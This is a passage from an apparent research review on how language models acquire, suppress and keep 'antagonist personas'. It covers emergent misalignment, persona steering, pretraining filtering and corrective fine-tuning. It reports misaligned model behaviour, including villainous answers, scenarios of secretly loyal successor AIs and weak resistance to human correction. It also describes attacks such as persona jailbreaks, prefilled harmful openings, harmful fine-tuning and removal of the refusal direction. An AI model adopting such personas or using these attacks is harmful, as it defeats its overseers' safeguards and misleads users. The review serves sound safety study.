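Steering the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature made it answer like a cartoon villain. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on controlling other people's lives. This model had not been through the harmful fine-tuning, so ordinary post-training had left in place a direction that could produce a villain. Steering the misaligned models away from the feature reduced their misalignment, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad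 legal advice, so in some models this feature is only part of the cause.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) reported similar features in Llama and Qwen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning never made more than 35% misaligned. In the other three models, steering along random features whose activity had shifted produced almost no misalignment, so steering alone doesn't explain the effect. But only about a fifth of the features that looked relevant from their descriptions had any effect, and in Qwen steering produced less misalignment than fine-tuning.

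Wang and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning would strengthen the toxic persona feature. They steered the original GPT-4o along the feature and measured how well the model predicted the training examples. Steering made it better at predicting bad advice and, in most cases, worse at predicting good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore improve the model's predictions just by strengthening a feature it already had.

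The change was also easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score close to zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even after training on 10,000 benign examples, misaligned answers came back when the system prompt was about coding.

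### Features of the helpful assistant

Harmful fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the features whose activity fell most. Many respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. In chats, the feature that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. When the researchers turned it back up, misalignment fell below 1% in all their misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

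Turning these features down in the original model had much less effect. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make a well-behaved model misbehave, whereas the misaligned-persona features could do both. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned-persona features drive misalignment and the helpful-assistant features protect against it. If so, a developer could restore good behaviour by strengthening the helpful-assistant features while leaving the antagonist persona as strong as before. Good answers and strong helpful-assistant features would then be weak evidence that the antagonist persona was gone.

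### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues mapped the characters available in three ordinary post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), whereas the OpenAI studies began with models that had already gone wrong. They chose 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded answers that did not take it on. They then averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers to find its position in activation space.

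They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading component had bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The roles were arranged along it in much the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles:

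$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

It points in much the same direction as the leading component.

When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. When steered further, it said it prayed to the god of the code. Jailbreaks that assign a harmful character worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and less often when the models were steered towards the assistant end.

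However, a model playing an angel is about as far from the assistant on this axis as one playing a demon, yet it gives fewer harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant was only moderately correlated with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). A model that leaves the assistant character is more likely to become an antagonist, but it may take on another kind of character instead.

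Models can also leave it when nobody is attacking them. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a floor $\tau$ on the model's position along the axis. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ now has length one, the rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

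where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position. If it falls below $\tau$, the rule raises it to $\tau$, and otherwise nothing changes. Applied across several layers, this cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability. But this is still suppression, because anyone who runs the model without the rule gets the old behaviour back.

Part of this structure seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers fed the post-trained Gemma's answers to its base model, they found nearly the same components. This shows that the base model can tell the characters apart when reading, but not that it could play them equally well. The researchers also steered base models along the axis taken from post-trained models. Steering towards the assistant end made the base models more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants. The assistant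 appears to have developed from helpful human characters, and later training could form an antagonist from characters already in the model in the same way.

### Harmful content behind a safe answer

Before the work on persona features, researchers had found signs of harmful material behind models' safe answers. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B, a chat model with safety training, disguised requests for harmful content, and it complied with 39% of them. When they passed activations from earlier layers straight to the final layer for the first token of each answer, the rate rose to 56%. They concluded that safety training had added safeguards at particular layers rather than removing the harmful content throughout the network.

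The model's compliance also depended on how it represented the user. When the researchers steered its activations away from representing the user as selfish, it complied with 52% of the requests.

These results are about harmful information, which a model can have without having a harmful character. They show that a model can refuse requests and still have dangerous knowledge, but they are only indirect evidence about antagonist personas. The measure was also generous, because a judge model counted any sign of willingness as a response.

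### Does a stored persona resurface, or does training build a new one?

Two accounts could explain how a model that gave sound financial advice becomes a crooked adviser after harmful fine-tuning. On the resurfacing account, the model learned such a character in pretraining, post-training suppressed it, and fine-tuning brings it back. On the construction account, the model had only general parts, such as knowledge of fraud, a contemptuous tone and the ability to deceive, and fine-tuning combines them into a new character.

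Most of the evidence from steering doesn't show whether a model contains a whole villain persona or only parts it can combine into one, because a direction that makes the model villainous could represent either the persona or one important part. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports such directions within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, but the parts could form that early too. The change in GPT-4o and its reversal were also fast, as we would expect if training only had to adjust how the model combines existing parts.

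The sparse autoencoder results make resurfacing look better supported than it is. An autoencoder trained before the harmful fine-tuning can represent the later model only by using features already in its dictionary. If fine-tuning had created a new character, the autoencoder would represent it as a mixture of old features. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find existing features that have strengthened or weakened, but not new ones.

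It is also possible that no character is involved. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), further fine-tuning can overwrite safety training, and the apparent shift in persona may just mean that the model gives more probability to bad text it learned in pretraining. But lost safety training can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similar results in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version misbehaved in a few narrow areas before harmful fine-tuning, and afterwards it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. Lost safety training may still contribute, since when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one.

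#### Evidence for resurfacing

The best evidence for resurfacing comes from Nadaf, who looked for the persona before doing any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same passages twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Because the passages were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas, including code and sports. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

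Adding these directions to the untouched model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned. Blocking them during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with a version of construction in which fine-tuning creates the link between bad behaviour in one subject and bad behaviour in another.

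But this doesn't show that the model already contained a complete antagonist persona. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to represent any reckless character. When Nadaf blocked them only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%. Either the antagonist persona depended largely on something other than these directions, or blocking them is less effective after training. Nadaf also studied only one post-trained model, so the directions could have come from post-training rather than pretraining.

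#### Evidence for construction

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that a model's behavior after harmful fine-tuning depended on which bad data it learned from, which is evidence against the idea that such training always brings back the same stored persona. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned AI. Yet when these last three models answered each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

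When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it also picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but 14% of the time if it was very harmful. Resurfacing could explain this if the stored villain lies about being one, but there would then have to be at least two stored villains, one who lies about himself and one who doesn't. Wang and colleagues likewise found that different datasets led to different patterns of bad behaviour, none of which matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The resurfacing account becomes more like construction as it needs more characters to explain the results.

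Costa and Vicente gave a questionnaire about moral values to misaligned models and to the original models playing toxic characters. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing these characters. Most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code rated both high, so they did not resemble the villains tested. Fine-tuning also changed how the models played unrelated characters. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Much of this change comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but the extra effect of insecure code suggests that the training did more than switch the model from one character to another.

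#### Can villain stories bring out a villain?

To find the kind of text the antagonist persona might have come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features they had found. Many of these documents concerned fictional villains, domination or manipulation. They turned a selection of the strongest matches into replies to suitable questions, cleaning up the formatting but keeping the content and tone, and fine-tuned three models on these replies. This seems like a good way to bring out an antagonist persona if one remained in the models, but misaligned answers never exceeded 4.6%, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent.

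The result changed when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. These made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. Similar questions and answers based on random documents made 4.0% misaligned. The topic evidently matters, but so does the form, which could be the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text. The experiment does not separate these two.

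Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model learned in pretraining to the role of assistant. This combines parts of both accounts and seems to fit the evidence best, provided that "character" can mean a loose set of related traits. Nadaf's results suggest that some of the links between those traits exist before harmful fine-tuning, while the differences between datasets suggest that fine-tuning shapes much of the resulting antagonist. If so, removing one antagonist from a model would leave material from which fine-tuning could form others.

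A more decisive test would compare the ordinary model with one pretrained without stories and quotations from villains but otherwise trained in the same way. If training on insecure code made both models malicious equally quickly, the comparison model's antagonist must have come from other material. If the comparison model took much longer, the ordinary model probably already contained an antagonist that the training could bring out. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing power to add or remove such documents during pretraining.

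## Does shaping character during pretraining remove antagonist personas?

Changing what a model reads in pretraining has not so far removed antagonist personas, though it looks like the most direct way to do so, because a model that never learned the character would have nothing to suppress. Most methods leave the villains in the training text and add a better character. Only filtering tries to keep the antagonist out, and a filtered model still became malicious when researchers fine-tuned it on bad advice. The added characters do change models' default choices, sometimes by a lot, and part of the change survives further training.

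### Four ways to change the text

The simplest option is filtering, which means deleting documents that a keyword list or a classifier marks as harmful.

Tagging keeps the harmful documents but labels them, so that the model learns to tell them apart from the rest. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried an early form of this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models in that study, which had about 100 million parameters, wrote less toxic text than fine-tuned ones. Its own experiments use a later version of tagging that scatters a special token through harmful documents. When the finished model writes, a search procedure extends several drafts at once and drops those in which the model is likely to produce the special token next. This works only if the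 model has learned what harmful text looks like, so tagging is designed to suppress antagonist personas, not remove them.

Developers can also add documents about AIs that behave well, such as news articles, lectures and stories, or insert short first-person comments into ordinary documents, written in the voice of the character they want the assistant to become. Both methods add to the training text without removing anything from it.

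### Does filtering keep the antagonist out?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a filter aimed at AI villains. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they deleted every document containing any of 221 names and terms, such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and every document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text.

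They then gave the models short scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model showed little preference for either action. Both models then went through the same post-training. When tested with a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the filtered model 28%, so the gap between them shrank from 14 percentage points to 6.

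The filter also deleted most discussion of AI, good or bad, but kept text about human swindlers and bullies, so what it removed was not an antagonist persona. The filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance.

Minder and colleagues filtered out harmful documents instead. Their filtered model did no better than the unfiltered one on moral dilemmas, but their classifier was very imprecise. When they rechecked 975 documents to which the classifier had given the worst score, they agreed with that score for 2.7% and judged 61% benign. The benign ones included domain-name records and chemical safety sheets. So we can't tell from either study what would happen if a developer filtered out villains in particular.

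Even a perfect filter leaves harmless text in the training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested how much harmful information a model can work out from such text, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They trained a small model on text about which drugs cause which effects, including dangerous ones. None of that text started from a dangerous effect and named a drug to cause it, which is what a poisoner would ask for.

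After post-training, the model refused direct requests of that kind, but it answered 31% of them when an attacker supplied the opening of its reply and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the dangerous text as warnings instead of deleting it raised those rates to 43% and 62%. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect reduced both rates almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

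This experiment concerns knowledge rather than character, and the model has only 135 million parameters, but the difficulty seems likely to carry over to character and to larger models. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from working out what a ruinous financial adviser would do might also have to delete much of what the model needs to give good financial advice.

Filtering can also leave a model worse at recognising harm. Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and varied how much of pretraining used only safe text. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests. The other models had also been trained on refusals and explanations of why things are harmful, so exposure to harmful text may not be what helped them. The result still counts against the idea that a model is safest when it is trained only on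 safe text.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect from adding text than from deleting it. They used other language models to write about 15 million documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in half of the documents and badly in the other half, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. They trained one model on the good examples and another on the bad ones, with the examples making up about 1% of each model's training text. They trained further models on the examples only during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected documents.

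The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training, and afterwards with the system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Documents about AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples only in midtraining | 6% | 14% |
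| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples only in midtraining | 67% | 42% |

These scenarios had matching documents in the added text, so the model might simply have learned the answers. To check this, the researchers tested it on another 1,503 scenarios that had no matching documents. Good examples still reduced misaligned choices on these from 40% to 6%, while bad examples spread throughout training made no difference. The good behaviour therefore generalised, at least to other scenarios of the same kind.

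The effect did not generalise much further. The added documents barely changed the models' scores on general personality traits such as agreeableness. They lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy somewhat, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. A persona should show up across unrelated questions, so the documents seem to have taught the models how an AI acts in a crisis more than they gave them a new character.

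The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include kind AIs, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, but the novels helped less than the documents about high-stakes choices. In another set of stories, the virtuous character was an invented entity with a special name, and these stories helped when the prompt told the model that it was that entity. This is some evidence that the training attaches good conduct to a named character, in which case other characters could keep their old conduct.

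The drop from 34% to 9% is large, but ordinary training can reach a similar rate. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size that had much more training, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt. Documents about good AIs may partly make up for post-training that rarely covers such scenarios. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training data mostly concerned misuse by users, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

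Adding good examples therefore works well by the standard of default absence. But none of the system prompts asked for a villain, so the experiment didn't test inaccessibility.

### Why did bad examples help?

The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model before post-training (51% against 45%) but fewer afterwards (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which argues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity and so makes toxicity easier to suppress in later training. Pretraining on text about thousands of treacherous AIs may similarly give a model a clearer representation of the behavior that post-training is meant to suppress.

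Other results fit this account. Sam and colleagues trained probes on models' activations to separate safe from harmful text, and the probes worked best when the model had seen tagged harmful text from the start. In a small-scale experiment, Minder and colleagues trained a model to comment on harmful documents it read, but not to predict the documents themselves. This removed most of the comments' benefit in getting the model to follow the developers' principles. That suggests a model may need to learn to predict harmful text before it can learn much from criticism of it, although the differences at this scale were only a few points.

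There are also reasons for doubt. The model given bad examples only in midtraining was more misaligned after post-training, at 42%, than the unfiltered model. If a clear representation is what helps, it must take longer than midtraining to form. The model given bad examples throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, before post-training had begun, even though the proportion of bad documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this, and they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

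If the explanation is right, the antagonist would be easier to suppress because the model represents it more clearly. But it would not have been removed, and someone could use the same representation to elicit it.

### Giving the assistant a character from the start

Minder and colleagues tried to build one particular character into the model from the start of pretraining, rather than only adding documents about AIs in general. They call this method Synthetic Persona Pretraining.

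The researchers began with a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, harm and the use of power. Another language model then read pretraining documents and wrote first-person reflections on them, which averaged 53 tokens and cited the relevant articles. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the total. They chose all the documents their classifier marked as harmful and an equal quantity of benign text. Each reflection followed a special assistant marker, which later also opened the assistant's replies in conversation.

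The method leaves the other characters intact. The model could not use a reflection when predicting the text after it, so it learned to continue each document as if the reflection were not there. It learned to write a swindler's next sentence and, separately, to write what the assistant thought of the swindler.

Post-training then had to connect the assistant users talk to with the character in the reflections, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. For this, they used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant replied in the same reflective style and cited the same constitution.

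The largest models had 3 billion parameters. In one test, only one of four actions complied with the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining chose it 67% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary model after the same post-training. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, it chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest. However, the ordinary model behaved best on resistance to human correction. This is worrying because developers rely on being able to correct a model whose character turns out badly.

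Most of the benefit appeared only after binding. Before post-training, the two models differed by 3 points on both the dilemmas and the constitution test. When the researchers post-trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts, the values from pretraining did not show up in the dilemmas.

Another experiment shows that binding did draw on pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections still cited that article in conversation, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did.

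Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but cannot install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. The first point is a problem for removal, because someone with access to the weights could presumably use further post-training to give the assistant a different character that the model also learned. The claim that post-training cannot install new values seems too strong for an experiment with one fairly light round of post-training on small models.

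The study also provides some evidence on inaccessibility. It tested 100 harmful requests wrapped in 16 well-known role-play jailbreaks. These almost never worked on any of the models, including the ordinary one, so the results can't show whether the reflections helped. A more persistent attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 45% of the time on average, and the reflections made less difference against it than against the other strong attacks. All of these tests measured harmful assistance rather than a hostile character.

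### Early or late?

Developers care whether they have to start shaping character at the beginning of pretraining, because they can apply a later method to an existing model. The studies disagree on this, apparently because they measured different things.

Minder and colleagues added the same reflections to one model's training data only in midtraining. That model was at least as resistant to jailbreaks as the model trained on them from the start, but its values hardly changed. In the dilemmas, the early model chose the risky option 19 points less often than the late one. For smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the gap was 4 points. The advantage of starting early may therefore grow with scale, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

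Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training worked nearly as well as those added early. When they added good examples only in the last 1% of training, using a tenth as much added text, the model made misaligned choices 9% of the time after post-training with the same system prompt. This was also the rate when good examples were added throughout. Their test scenarios closely resembled the added documents, whereas the dilemmas in the other study did not resemble the reflections. The results may differ because late training can teach a model what an AI should do in familiar situations, but values that carry over to unfamiliar ones take longer to learn.

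Sam and colleagues started training models on rewritten harmful text, refusals and (in some versions) tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models. With the search procedure that avoids tagged text, starting at 0% was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Starting later also meant less safety text overall, but the safest models were not simply those trained on the most or the least of it. The study measured compliance with harmful requests, so it is better evidence about when to teach refusal than about when to teach character.

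### Does the good character last?

Researchers have found that much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on a single direction in its activations. Minder and colleagues estimated this direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then altered each model's weights so that the model could no longer use it. Every model lost most of its resistance to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most. Minder and colleagues suggest that a sharper representation of harm may give an attacker a better target. One would expect this drawback if bad examples help by making the antagonist clearer.

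After the researchers deleted the direction for refusal, the models that had seen reflections from the start kept their lead on the constitution test and the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take this to mean that values lie deeper in the model than refusals and are harder to remove. The result does show that the two are at least partly separate. But the researchers didn't delete a direction for the values, so we can't tell much from this result about how well the values would survive the same attack.

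Further training the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching made all of them worse on both tests of values, though the early models again kept their lead. Refusals declined more, with compliance with plain harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and refusals.

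Good behaviour was more stable in Tice and colleagues' experiments. When they trained their models further on 1.9 million conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions, each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same as it was after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* therefore provides better evidence than most work in this area that good behaviour lasts through further training on harmless data.

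The effect of a much smaller intervention did not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. This may be another case where the effects of late training didn't last, since they added the documents after pretraining, but they also used far fewer documents than the larger studies, which used millions.

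All these experiments test whether a good character persists, which is different from testing whether an antagonist stays away.

### A few conflicting examples

Further training can undo what a model learned in midtraining, even when that training is not hostile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set, using 190 million tokens per set.

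They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the fairest and cheapest choices differed, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time. So midtraining had determined which motive the model learned from ambiguous examples, as advocates of midtraining hope it will.

But when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the fairest, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In chat, it could still explain the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so a developer who assessed its character by talking to it would not have noticed the change.

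The size of the drop makes sense because the 164 examples were the only evidence in fine-tuning about which motive the model should follow. The other 98% fitted both motives equally well. In terms of the persona selection model, midtraining set the starting odds and a small amount of clear evidence overturned them. Real post-training data contains many mistakes and mixed incentives, and some of these could be clear evidence for the wrong character.

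The same weakness affected the model trained to choose the cheapest crew. When 2% of examples favoured the charter, the model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. This suggests that a few well-chosen examples could also override a bad disposition that a model learned from documents. But the model would presumably still know what the documents taught it, as it did with the charter.

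Midtraining also helped only partly with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Midtraining was weakest for behaviour that developers can't demonstrate, which is where they would most like it to work.

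Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning on an ambiguous task, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is mixed. As Baines and colleagues report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the benefits of documents about a constitution can persist through reinforcement learning. *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that such effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason.

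A preference for cheap crews in one invented game is not villainous, and it is much narrower than a persona. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. Still, the failure of durability was clear, and it held across three models and various amounts of midtraining.

### Harmful fine-tuning brings out an antagonist anyway

Among these studies, the closest test of removal is an experiment on emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They used the unfiltered model, the filtered model, one given good examples throughout pretraining, and one given bad examples throughout. All four became broadly misaligned, and none of the changes to the pretraining text gave consistent protection. After training on risky financial advice, the model given good examples recommended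 absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The filtered model is the most informative case, because it was trained on very little text about AI villains and still became malicious. The antagonist persona may come from human characters, which the filter left in the text. This would be consistent with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, which activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious people. Or fine-tuning may build the persona from more general material that no practical filter would remove.

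The experiment can't show which of these explanations is correct. It also isn't a proper test of removal, because the researchers compared the models after the same amount of fine-tuning instead of counting how many examples each one needed.

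## Does corrective fine-tuning remove an antagonist persona?

Corrective fine-tuning can make an antagonist persona rare in ordinary conversations, often with little data, but no experiment has shown that it removes one. It means giving a finished, badly behaved model more training on good behaviour, which takes far less compute than changing the pretraining text. Some of these fixes alter little more than the opening words of a response. Others last even when the model is then trained on thousands more bad examples, but they may still leave the bad behaviour intact in contexts that the corrective training didn't cover.

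### Fixes that are only a few words deep

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$ and raises the probability of each token of $y$, given the tokens before it. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the good response that comes before token $t$. The model therefore practises continuing good responses, but never practises getting out of a bad one. If a financial adviser has already written "Put everything into", nothing in the training examples shows what should come next.

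In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so it can learn to correct only the mistakes it still makes. Once it has learned to begin its responses sensibly, it rarely produces a bad opening and so gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much this matters for refusals. The probability of a harmful response $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

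$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. Suppose it makes the crooked adviser's opening words 10,000 times rarer and changes nothing else. Ruinous advice also becomes 10,000 times rarer, but anyone who can start the model's reply with those words still gets ruinous advice as often as before the training.

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally refused, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning the chat version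 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and changed the first few tokens most.

They then trained the chat model on 256 examples of recovery. In half the cases, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, starting the model's response with five harmful tokens produced a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time, and starting it with 40 did so 4.5% of the time. Further training on harmful examples could still make the model answer harmful requests, though often to a lesser extent than before.

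Later work has made refusals hold further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preferences in stages suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can still differ between harmful and harmless text deep into a response, most clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model that has started a harmful answer may still be able to detect that it is harmful.

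These experiments concern refusals, which tend to have stock openings. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A crooked financial adviser and an honest one might both begin by asking how much the user has saved, so a fix for an antagonist persona probably can't rely on the first few words to the same extent. The fix could still be shallow in a broader sense, covering only the situations that came up in training.

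### Do models spring back?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation of why fixes fail. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more text than alignment did.

Their argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A passage to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a passage with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. Ji and colleagues imagine one model of limited size compressing three datasets: a large one from pretraining, a small one from alignment, and an even smaller one from later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two. If the sizes are $|D_1|$, $|D_2|$ and $|D_3|$, their theorem states that

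$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If pretraining used a million times as much text as alignment, later fine-tuning would damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem is a weak guide to real training. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets jointly, but developers train on them one after another, and the order can matter a great deal. It also assumes that the data follow a particular power-law distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory. And a model can fit its alignment data less well without returning to its pre-alignment behavior.

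Their experiments are more informative. In one, they trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was steeper in larger versions of Qwen (they tested 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

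This suggests that more corrective data won't make a fix permanent. But the later training always directly opposed the earlier training, so the models may have learned from the unsafe examples rather than returned to pretrained behaviour. Later training on neutral data would better distinguish the two explanations.

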